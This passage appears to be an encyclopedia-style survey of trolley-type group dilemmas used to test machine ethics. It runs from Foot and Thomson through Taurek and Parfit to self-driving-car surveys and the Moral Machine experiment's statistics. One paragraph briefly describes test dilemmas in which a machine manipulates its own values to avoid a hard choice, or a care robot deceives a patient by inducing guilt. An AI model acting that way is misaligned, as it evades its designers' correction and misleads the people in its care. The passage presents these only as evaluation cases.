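# Trade-offs between groups of people in dilemmas used to test machine ethics

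## How dilemmas about groups of people came to be put to machines

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems can make ethical decisions and how to check those decisions. Researchers in the field often test a system with a *group dilemma*, a case in which every option leaves some group of people worse off than another option would. A group can be a single person, as when a self-driving car's brakes fail with five pedestrians ahead and one in the only other lane. The best-known example is the trolley problem, which philosophers had debated for decades before engineers took it up. Trolley problems are still among the common ways of testing the moral competence of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, according to *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026).

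### Foot's tram driver

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) used a runaway tram to think about abortion. She wanted to know what people may do when the interests of human beings conflict. She looked for parallel cases among adults and children to set aside, for a while, the question of whether a fetus has the same rights as they do.

Her subject was the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic ethics. It holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend, either as an end or as a means. Catholics who relied on it could accept a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman, because the surgeon foresees the fetus's death but doesn't intend it, but they rejected an operation that crushes the fetus's skull to save a woman in labour.

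Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on the track ahead and one is on the other, and the tram will kill everyone on the track it takes. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and threatens bloodshed unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who the culprit is, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent person.

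The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases by whether the death is intended. If the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him, but the judge's plan requires the innocent man's death. Foot had once found this explanation conclusive, but in the essay she instead distinguished negative duties, to refrain from harming people, from positive duties, to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he has only negative duties to weigh and should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the duty not to injure is in general stricter than the duty to help.

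Her medical cases divide in the same way. A doctor is about to give one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug when five more patients arrive, each of whom could be saved by a fifth of the dose. All six *need* the drug, meaning that they would suffer serious harm without it, whereas they might merely prefer a bed by the window. The doctor has to choose whom to aid, and Foot thought it clear that the five should have the drug. (G. E. M. Anscombe, replying in the same issue of the journal, did not think the doctor would wrong anyone by treating the one.) Foot distinguished this from killing a healthy person to make a life-saving serum from the body, because that would mean injuring one person to aid others.

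The two explanations agree on the cases so far but differ on the following one. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but doing so would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death would be an unintended side effect, so double effect gives no reason to treat this case differently from the case of the drug. Foot thought the two cases were plainly different, and the distinction between injuring and aiding explains the difference.

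She then went back to abortion. She thought it reasonable for a doctor to kill the child, by whatever method, if mother and child would both die otherwise. If the doctor can save either one but not both, the only question is which to save. The hardest case is one where the child would survive the mother's death. She wrote that the Catholic verdict against intervening might be correct there, even though the reason for it was wrong, if the case is strictly parallel to those involving adults, but she took no position on whether it is.

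### Thomson's switch and footbridge

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) described a case that the distinction between injuring and aiding does not fit. The driver of a trolley (tram) has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. A driver who did nothing would kill the five, whereas a passer-by who did nothing would only let them die. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, the passer-by must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw it.

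She compared this with a surgeon who has five dying patients in need of organs. A healthy young man at the clinic for his yearly check-up is a perfect match, but he refuses to donate. Everybody she asked said that the surgeon may not kill him for his organs. Yet the surgeon and the passer-by both choose between killing one person and letting five die, so neither the death toll nor the difference between killing and letting die can explain why people judge the two cases differently.

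One possible difference between the cases is that the surgeon uses the young man. Without him, the surgeon could not save the five, whereas the passer-by could still save them if the side track were empty. Thomson tested this idea with her loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the heavy man standing on it will stop the trolley. Here the passer-by needs the man too. She could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference, so she gave the idea up.

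Her own proposal has two conditions. A person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe a serious right of the one. The passer-by satisfies both, since moving a trolley to another track does not in itself wrong anybody. The surgeon fails the first condition, because the threat to the patients is organ failure, and the operation does not redirect it to the young man.

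The footbridge case fails the second condition. Someone on a bridge over the track can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man into its path. The trolley would then threaten him instead of the five, just as it threatens the workman on the side track. But pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if the trolley misses him. On this account, people reach different verdicts on cases with the same death toll because they judge how the one person dies as well as how many die.

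Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the trolley problem. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be an exemption only for redirecting threats. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she later came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, and argues that this change of mind was a mistake.

### From trams to cars

Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, set out a version for self-driving cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his tunnel problem, you are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out and trips in front of the entrance to a narrow tunnel. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the rock beside the tunnel and kill you.

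Millar was more interested in who should decide what the car does than in what it should do. He argued that the choice is an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and that medicine leaves such decisions to the patient. He compared a manufacturer that builds in one answer for everyone to a doctor who gives chemotherapy without asking the patient. He conceded that designers cannot get the passenger's consent for every choice, and suggested that they seek it only for choices serious enough to warrant it.

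The site then put the tunnel problem to its readers as a *forced choice*, a question format that offers only the two harmful options, with no "treat equally", "toss a coin" or "undecided". In Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64% of respondents wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. Nearly half called the question easy, and they were split about evenly between the two options, which shows that people can be confident of opposite answers. Asked who should settle the matter, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. The respondents were 93 men and 20 women who read a robotics website and chose to answer, so the percentages can't be used to estimate public opinion.

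Crash cases multiplied after that. Travis LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes a typical one, in which a car about to crash must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its driver. The usual argument for studying such cases is that, although they are rare, a car that meets one will still do something, and what it does will depend on how people programmed or trained it. Their rarity makes the problem worse for a system that learns from examples, because it will have seen few crashes.

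In Foot's tram case, the reader knows nothing about the workmen except how many stand on each track. When the cases moved from trams to cars, writers began to describe the people at risk. A *personal feature* is a characteristic of those people, such as age, sex, fitness or social status. A *structural feature* is a characteristic of the situation, such as how many people are at risk or whether the vehicle must swerve to spare them. The Moral Machine experiment, a very large online survey of crash cases, varied both kinds of feature.

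### Why engineers wanted test cases

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Vivek Nallur surveyed the robots, vehicles and programs that researchers had tried to build some form of ethics into. He found no consensus on which ethical theory to use, how to implement it, or how to tell whether an implementation worked. The most popular way to evaluate an implementation was to simulate an ethical dilemma, and the most popular dilemma was the trolley problem.

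Unlike the trolley problem, the three other dilemmas he listed do not set one group of people against another. In the burning room, a robot has to decide whether to risk being destroyed for an object without knowing how much the owner values it. In "Cake or death", a machine is still learning whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and may manipulate its own values to avoid the hard choice. In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot discovers that it can get a patient to exercise by lying and inducing guilt.

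The designers of one robot in the survey gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Every few seconds the robot predicted the results of its next action and gave a negative score to any breach of the laws. Nallur pointed out that a small coding error, even a typo that the computer accepts, could reverse the robot's priorities. The only way to find out whether this has happened is to put the robot in difficult situations and watch, which is slow and expensive. Simulated dilemmas are cheaper, which helps to explain the demand for them.

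Dilemmas can also test machines of any design. Every such machine has a *decision rule*, a procedure that picks one option from those available, such as "take the track with fewer people on it". The rule may be written by hand, learned from data or implicit in a model's answers. A tester can give the same trolley case to all of these machines and compare their choices. Nallur expected engineers to keep using dilemmas until someone offered them another objective test.

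*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a difficulty for engineers. Verifying a system means establishing that it meets its requirements, but for many trolley problems nobody can state the requirement, because people disagree about the right answer. One response is to write the rule out in full and have the people it will affect approve it. Dennis and Fisher doubted that approval is enough, because of an experience of their own.

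Programmers had designed a simulated smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, which Foot had examined. In the simulation, a fire breaks out after dark. The program counts people reaching safety as +10 and having the lights on as −1, for the electricity. The good effect far outweighs the bad one, but the doctrine also forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People need the lights on to find their way out, so the program rules the evacuation impermissible. The programmers had not foreseen this, and they thought many other people would have missed it too.

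A test exposed the fault only because everybody agrees that a burning house should be evacuated, whereas people do not all agree on what to do in a trolley problem.

### Three uses of a dilemma

People now use group dilemmas to probe moral theories, record public opinion and grade machines. The result means something different in each use, even when the wording of the case is identical.

Foot and Thomson used dilemmas to probe moral theories. According to *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), such dilemmas exist because the major moral theories give conflicting verdicts on them. The philosopher changes one detail, sees whether the verdict changes too, and asks which principle would explain the result. LaCroix describes the conclusion as conditional: if your intuitions are roughly these, then this distinction explains why. Tram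 cases suit this method because readers have fewer settled opinions about them than about abortion. The method doesn't require an agreed answer, but it usually requires comparing several cases.

The Robohub poll asked for opinions, so it had no wrong answers, and its result is a set of percentages. To assess that result, readers need to know who answered and which options they had.

Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, argued that some dilemmas can serve as benchmarks, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a measure of performance on them. Grading a machine on these cases requires an answer key, which can come from a survey, so that a machine scores well when it chooses as most people do. Using a survey this way treats a record of opinion as a list of correct answers, which LaCroix calls a category mistake. The practice is still common. *ABHBench* (2026), a recent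 benchmark, describes prevailing tests as measuring whether a model's choices match human moral standards. Kierans and colleagues distinguish this from testing whether a model can correctly apply a moral principle, and note that a model could succeed at either task while failing the other.

Designers can also write the answer key themselves. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small simulated worlds, modelled on the trolley problem, for programs that learn by trial and reward. In one of them, five people die if the program does nothing, three die if it throws a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. The designer ranks two norms, "avoid personal harm" (no pushing) and "minimise harm" (as few deaths as possible), and the scoring formula gives the higher norm 200 times the weight of the lower. Scores run from 0 to 1. With "avoid personal harm"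 on top, throwing the switch scores about 0.997 and pushing the bystander about 0.004. With the ranking reversed, pushing scores highest of the three options, at about 0.80, and throwing the switch scores about 0.40.

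## What a forced choice shows about conflicting needs

MoralityGym's scores depend on which norm the designer ranks first, but some features of a group dilemma hold under any ranking. Foot's case of the scarce drug, which can save either one patient or five others, shows them simply. The argument has four steps:

1. Each group needs something.
2. No available option meets both needs.
3. No option is best for everyone. Each group does best under an option that meets its own need, so an option that was best for both would have to meet both needs, and step 2 rules that out.
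4. A decision rule picks one of the available options. Whichever it picks, somebody's need goes unmet.

Leaving the drug in the cupboard is also an option, and it meets nobody's need. A coin toss gives both groups a chance of getting the drug, but one group still goes without. The conflict arises only because both groups need the drug. If the one patient merely preferred it to an equally effective tablet, the doctor could treat all six.

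Every possible rule would leave a need unmet in such a case, so that alone is no reason to fault a machine. People can still fault it for wasting the drug or saving the wrong group, but they can't tell from this argument which group that is.

### Conflicting needs and contradictory principles

A doctor cannot obey the rule "give the drug to everyone who needs it to live" when there is too little of the drug. The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that this kind of conflict does not make a rule contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes her definition, on which rules are consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable", whatever circumstances arise in that world. The doctor's rule is consistent because a doctor could always obey it in a world where the drug never ran short. The rules "keep the pharmacy open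 all night" and "keep the pharmacy shut all night" are inconsistent because a pharmacist could not obey both in any possible world.

Marcus thought the duties in such cases are real. As Greenspan (1983) summarises her view, a doctor with two patients equally in need ought to save each of them, even though he cannot save both. His problem is not only that he is unsure which one to save.

Ranking rules, as MoralityGym does, can settle a conflict between two of them, but a single rule can also produce conflicting duties. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Her duties to the two children come from the same rule, so ranking it against other rules cannot settle which child she should save.

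Some philosophers deny that anyone ever has two such duties. They can derive a contradiction by adding two principles: that people can do whatever they ought to do, and that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. If the doctor ought to save the one and ought to save the five, then the doctor ought to save all six and therefore can, but in this case the doctor can't. Philosophers who accept both principles conclude that the doctor's only duty is to save either the one or the five. They point out that few people would blame a rescuer who could save only one of two drowning swimmers, whichever one the rescuer chose. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) likewise holds that choosing among equally needy people is not in itself a genuine moral dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on the help.

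This dispute is about duties, and the argument about needs holds whichever side is right. A patient who goes without the drug dies whether or not the doctor owed it to him. Group dilemmas are dilemmas in a looser sense of the word. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a chapter on the psychology of these decisions, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane find it natural to use the word when people cannot help everyone who needs help.

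Consistent rules can still conflict in a particular case, so consistency alone does not settle what to do. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. These duties are consistent because they would never conflict in a world without perjury, but a lawyer whose client has just lied cannot fulfil both. Similarly, the designers of a machine need a procedure for choosing which need to leave unmet, as well as consistent principles.

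### Three options and four rules

Philosophers have proposed several such procedures, and they can give different answers in the same case. Suppose that three options would cause the following units of harm to five people and one other person.

| | Each of the five | The one | Total harm | Largest individual harm | Gap between best and worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
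| Option 2 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Option 3 | 25 | 25 | 150 | 25 | 0 |

We assume that all six start out equally well off and that a unit of harm is equally bad for whoever suffers it. Derek Parfit made the same kind of assumption about benefits in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), but warned that the differences between real people are much less precise than such figures suggest.

The *total rule* picks the option with the least harm summed over everyone, which is option 2. Adding up people's gains and losses to rank the options is a form of *aggregation*. (The word can also mean combining many people's judgments into one ranking.)

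The *worst-off rule*, also known as maximin, picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. Here it picks option 1, where nobody suffers more than 20. The rule depends on how badly off people end up, which can differ from how much they lose. If each of the five had already suffered 70 units of harm, option 1 would leave them at 90, and the rule would pick option 2, where the worst-off person is at 80. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) illustrates the difference with a choice between saving one person with arthritis from blindness and saving many blind people from arthritis. Blindness is the greater loss, but anyone who isn't helped will end up with both conditions, so the worst-off rule gives no special priority to the person about to go blind.

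The *equality rule* picks the option with the smallest gap between the best and worst off. Here that is option 3, even though it is worse than option 1 for all six people. The five suffer 25 instead of 20, and the one suffers 25 instead of nothing. This result illustrates the *levelling-down objection*, which Parfit used against the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, making everybody worse off would be an improvement in one respect whenever it made them equal.

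Most people who value equality also value other things, so a designer might add an inequality penalty of *w* units for every unit of the gap to the total harm. Option 2 has the lowest score if *w* is below one third, and option 1 does if *w* is between one third and 2.5. Above 2.5, option 3 again has the lowest score, although it is worse than option 1 for everybody. Parfit thought that people who care about both equality and total benefit have no principled way to weigh one against the other, and can only say that a particular decision seems right.

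Some people also object to unequal shares because they think it unfair to treat people differently, without having to say that option 3 is better than option 1 in any way. Parfit also described a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed, so that inequality between the two halves cannot cause envy or give one half power over the other. Half the people could be at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 140. Someone who prefers 140 for everyone, despite the lower average, may think inequality is bad in itself, or may instead think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

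The *priority rule* puts that last idea into practice by giving extra weight to the worse off. One version raises each person's harm to a power *k* and adds up the results. When *k* is 1, this is the total rule. When *k* is 2, option 1 scores 2,000, option 2 scores 6,400 and option 3 scores 3,750, so the rule picks option 1. The rule switches from option 2 to option 1 when *k* is about 1.16. It never picks option 3 for any positive *k*, because an option that is worse for everybody than another option always has a higher score.

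The priority rule avoids levelling down because it gives no value to equality as such. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the rule therefore leaves out something egalitarians care about. Suppose some people are at level 20 and others at level 10, and everyone's level then rises a hundredfold, to 2,000 and 1,000. Many would call this better overall, but the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000, and Temkin thinks it hard to deny that the inequality is worse.

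A coin toss could also decide between options 1 and 2, giving all six people a 50% chance of escaping harm. Their *risk*, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, would still differ: 10 units for each of the five and 40 for the one. A lottery with a four-in-five chance of option 1 would give everybody the same risk of 16, which is lower than the certain 25 of option 3. Once the lot is drawn, though, only the five or only the one would be harmed. Engineers face the same choice of rules when they divide collision risk among road users, as do hospitals when they allocate organs.

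### Whether the numbers should count

The best-known defence of the coin toss concerns a case where everyone stands to lose the same amount. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) returned to Foot's drug case. Foot favoured saving the five, but Taurek said that if all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance of survival. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

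Taurek began with a variation in which the one patient is David, a friend of the drug's owner. Many people would allow the owner to save David. But Taurek thought a personal preference would not cancel a real duty to prevent the worse outcome. If the owner had signed a contract to deliver the drug to the five, nobody would think his preference for David released him from it. Taurek concluded that people should either condemn saving David or admit that there was no duty to save the five in the first place.

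Taurek next supposed that the drug belongs to David. Someone tells David to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, and David asks, "Worse for whom?" Each outcome is worse for whoever dies in it. Taurek could not explain what it would mean for an outcome to be worse without being worse for someone or for some purpose. He also refused to add up the losses, because when five people die, no single person suffers a loss five times as great. He would rescue five objects from a fire rather than one if he valued them all equally, but he cared about people differently, because of what each person's loss would mean to that person.

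In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley identifies the principle that Taurek seems to rely on: each person should have the greatest chance of survival compatible with everyone else having the same chance. The word "greatest" rules out locking the drug away, which would give all six patients an equal chance of zero.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit replied that David may save himself because he may give priority to his own life. This permission doesn't extend to a stranger who would lose nothing by saving the five. The same reply covers friends, since losing someone you love would harm you greatly. Parfit also defended adding up different people's pains. One person might reasonably judge that fifty minor headaches on different days would be worse than one migraine, even though the headaches would never all hurt at once. If that sum makes sense within one life, he argued, it makes sense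 across fifty lives. He thought that giving everyone equal weight means saving the larger number, because each additional person adds the same weight.

Parfit's reply is convincing about permissions. His argument about headaches shows that it makes sense to add up suffering, but someone could accept that and still doubt that many small pains, added together, justify imposing a great pain on someone else.

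Other philosophers try to justify saving the five by comparing claims one person at a time instead of adding up losses. T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1998 that the one patient's claim balances the claim of any one of the five, and that the other four then break the tie. If the doctor tossed a coin, those four could complain that their lives had made no difference to the decision. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) also holds that the extra people's losses should count for something, even if they do not combine into a greater loss. Michael Otsuka has disputed whether such a tie-break avoids aggregation.

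Ignoring numbers also causes trouble when the groups overlap. Suppose a doctor can save only Ann, both Ann and Ben, or only Cara. Saving Ann and Ben is better than saving Ann alone, because Ben gains and nobody loses. If saving Cara is exactly as good as saving Ann, it must be worse than saving both Ann and Ben, so the numbers count. Taurek could reply that saving Ann and saving Cara aren't exactly equal, even though neither is better, but a programmer would then have to write a rule for options that have no ranking. In a footnote, Taurek admitted that it was not obvious how his view would handle overlapping groups, and *Don’t Count on Taurek* argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices.

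In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Rob Lawlor argues that numbers count, but that the moral value of a fair coin toss can outweigh a small difference between the groups, for example when the choice is between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

Comparing people one at a time does not always favour the larger group. In the three-option example, the one person would suffer 80 units of harm under option 2, whereas none of the five would suffer more than 20 under option 1. The one person has the strongest individual claim, so this method favours option 1, while the total rule favours option 2. Taurek's remarks about pain also point towards option 1. He thought it contemptible for a group of people, each facing a lesser pain, to ask one person to bear a greater pain for their sake.

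### What people approve and what they would buy

These cases have conflicts built into them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan looked for a conflict in what people want from self-driving cars. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 with a total of 1,928 participants in the United States, who each earned 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

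In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, which varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a relative. They still rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the moral scale. But when they pictured a relative beside them, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

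In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points both for morality and as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's self-sacrificing cars while riding in one that protects its passenger.

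Governments could require all cars to minimise deaths, but the participants disliked that idea too. In the fifth survey, agreement with legal enforcement averaged below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that regulation might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a technology that prevents accidents in other ways.

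The surveys show that people can approve of a rule for everyone and still want an exception for themselves. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so the two sides of this conflict are not fixed groups. McConnell describes how people who follow the same principle can come into conflict. If everyone ought to advance their own interests, and two people would each gain most from owning the same piece of land, then each ought to get it. Similarly, the rule "Protect your own passengers" is clear for each car, but two cars on a collision course may not both be able to follow it.

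The size of the gap is less certain, because participants were rating imaginary purchases and the scenarios told them exactly who would die. The gap also depends on whether people imagine riding with others. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reads the third survey as showing a slight preference for the death-minimising car among people who imagined riding alone, and notes that the average car carries fewer than 1.5 people. Extra passengers also make the car less likely to sacrifice its occupants, because a car that minimised deaths would not kill four passengers to save three pedestrians. In the sixth survey, however, even people who imagined riding alone were reluctant to let the government regulate the choice.

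### Whether the conflict is only stipulated

The author of a group dilemma can stipulate that the brakes have failed and that there is no third lane, whereas a real driver might find one. One might therefore object that the needs in the dilemma conflict only because its author says so. Bonnefon and colleagues answered that, with millions of self-driving cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen.

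That prediction is plausible, but their surveys contain no crash data. They also made the usual point that a car needs some rule even for cases it may never encounter, but this doesn't mean designers need a special rule for choosing victims. "Brake as hard as possible and stay in lane" is also a rule, and it covers these cases without comparing the groups.

Parfit defended simplified cases more modestly. He set aside questions of what people deserve or already own because he thought some real cases don't raise them. He said that once we reach a conclusion about those cases, we can ask how widely it applies.

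One possible case like Foot's, even an invented one, is enough to refute the universal claim that a good enough rule would never leave anybody's need unmet. Invented numbers can also prove that two rules differ, as the three-option example does for the total rule and the worst-off rule. But invented cases and numbers can't show how often such conflicts occur or which group ought to lose. To apply the four-step argument to an actual crash, an investigator would need evidence that both groups faced serious harm and that the car had no safe alternative.

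A dilemma also begins after most of the useful choices have passed. Marcus argued that because even consistent rules can conflict, people should arrange their lives and institutions so that conflicts happen less often. A hospital can order more of the drug, and a car can slow down before a blind bend. A test that starts after the drug has run short or the brakes have failed cannot measure whether a machine would have taken these precautions.

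The forced-choice format removes further possibilities. In the three-option example, it would remove the coin toss and leave only options 1 and 2. A hundred people who shared Taurek's view of the drug case would have to name a group to save, and if they answered at random, about fifty would choose each side. The same result could come from a hundred people who firmly disagreed about which group to save.

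## Measuring which group people would spare

A poll like Robohub's shows which of two victims people would spare, but not why. If most people would save two girls on a crossing and sacrifice an old man in a car, they may care about age, sex, numbers or who is a passenger. To separate these reasons, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan joined a larger team that built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged a series of imaginary crashes. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

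### The screen and the session

The site opened in English in June 2016 and later added nine other languages. A visitor saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car stayed on course in one picture and swerved in the other, and skull icons marked the characters who would die. The visitor answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture, so every dilemma was a forced choice. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

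A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six features, with two for each. Every dilemma also varied three other features: whether the car had to swerve, who was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

| Feature | Contrast | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans or pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | Higher or lower | 58,547 |
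| Sex | Female or male | 791 |
| Age | Younger or older | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter or less fit | 461 |
| Number | More or fewer characters | 1,168,629 |
| Intervention | Stay or swerve | × 2 |
| Position | Pedestrians or passengers | × 3 |
| Law | Legal or illegal crossing | × 3 |

Position has three versions because both groups can be on foot, or either one can be in the car. Law also has three versions because some crossings have no signal. The first six rows add up to 1,421,927 combinations, and multiplying by 18 gives about 25.6 million scenarios.

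For an age dilemma, the program drew one to five pairs, with repeats allowed, from six kinds: boy and man, man and elderly man, boy and elderly man, and the same three for females. It put the younger member of each pair on one side and the older member on the other, so the two groups matched in size and sex. For a number dilemma, it put identical groups on both sides and then added one or more characters, up to four, to one side. These dilemmas never set five elderly people against one child, so the experiment's evidence on numbers mostly concerns choices between a group and the same group with extra characters.

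Even 39.6 million answers are too few to measure opinion on each scenario separately. Two of every thirteen dilemmas were about number, which gives roughly 6 million answers for 21 million possible scenarios, or fewer than one answer for every three scenarios. The researchers therefore pooled answers across scenarios. For example, a visitor who spares two boys on the crossing rather than two old men in the car provides evidence about preferences for both age and pedestrians or passengers. Pooling reduces the number of answers needed, but the team also wanted to compare all nine features across countries and kinds of people, and each comparison uses only part of the data.

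### The average marginal component effect

The team used conjoint analysis, a method that political scientists also use to study how voters choose between candidates. Respondents choose between options that differ in several features at once, and the experimenter varies the features at random. The result for each feature is its *average marginal component effect* (AMCE): the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when that feature changes, averaged over all the other features. For age, the formula is:

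AMCE = Σ *w*(*r*) × [*P*(spare | younger, *r*) − *P*(spare | older, *r*)]

Here *r* is one combination of the other features, and *w*(*r*) is its weight in the average. The weights add up to 1. The following example uses invented figures and includes only one other feature, the position of the two groups.

| Position | Weight | Respondents spare the younger group | Respondents spare the older group | Difference |
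|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups on foot | 1/3 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| One group in the car | 2/3 | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

If the effect is 0.60 in one third of the scenarios and 0.40 in the other two thirds, the AMCE is 1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.40, or about 0.47. With equal weights, the same answers would give 0.50. An AMCE therefore describes respondents' choices over a particular mix of scenarios. The Moral Machine showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, but they did not try to match the mix of situations on real roads.

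To estimate the effects, the researchers recorded each group in each dilemma as 1 if the visitor spared it and 0 if not, and compared the averages by linear regression. The effects can be read as causal because the features of the dilemmas varied at random. For example, younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be crossing legally, so the law can't explain why visitors favoured younger groups. The method also assumes that visitors would answer a dilemma the same way wherever it came in the session and whichever picture was on the left. The estimates were similar for all 13 places in the session and for both sides of the screen.

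However, the features could not vary completely freely. Passengers, for example, cannot cross a road illegally. *ConjointNet* (2025), which reanalyses the data, notes that the Moral Machine lacked the fully randomised design that conjoint analysis requires. Awad and colleagues handled this by comparing passengers with pedestrians only where there was no signal, and legal with illegal crossing only where both groups were on foot. This removes the bias as long as the features vary at random within each subset, but the nine effects then do not all come from the same scenarios.

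### Reading the age effect

The published AMCE for age is 0.49, which is easy to misread as saying that 49% of people would spare the young. It is a difference between two probabilities. Every age dilemma in the main analysis had a younger and an older group, and the visitor had to spare exactly one of them. If visitors spared the younger group with probability *p*, they spared the older group with probability 1 − *p*. The difference between these is 0.49, so *p* is 0.745. Visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5% of the time. ("Younger" includes adults facing elderly people as well as children.)

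The figure also depends on every age dilemma setting young against old. If half of them had instead involved two groups of the same age, visitors could have spared only one group in each, so young and old groups would both have survived half the time in those dilemmas. Overall, young groups would have survived 62.25% of the time and old groups 37.75%, and the AMCE would have fallen to 0.245 without any change in people's views on age.

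The site added a small number of such pairs late on, but the main results exclude them. According to Awad and colleagues, giving them equal weight would halve the effects of species, status, sex, age and fitness, increase three others, and not change the effect of number. The ranking of the nine features therefore depends partly on the design. Any study that uses the figures as a benchmark, as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does to score language models, needs the same kinds of pair for a fair comparison.

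### What visitors chose

Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for people crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people and women. The two weakest preferences were for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving. The last effect was 0.06, so visitors chose to stay on course about 53% of the time. Thomson's central question was whether someone may intervene, but whether the car swerved made little difference to visitors, who were judging it from outside.

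The random dilemmas made it possible to compare single characters. Replacing a lone adult with a girl raised the probability that visitors would spare that side by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16. Visitors most favoured babies, girls, boys and pregnant women. A criminal ranked between a cat and a dog.

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves, and 492,921 did. Awad and colleagues examined age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. No group they examined reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

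Individuals can still disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated each participant's preferences separately in four datasets. On allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people mostly disagreed about how much a feature should count. In the Moral Machine data, they also disagreed about whether it should count for or against someone. Men and women can have similar averages even when individual men, and individual women, want opposite things.

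### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled each effect to show how far a country stood above or below the others, and used a clustering program to group countries with similar profiles. It produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
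- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

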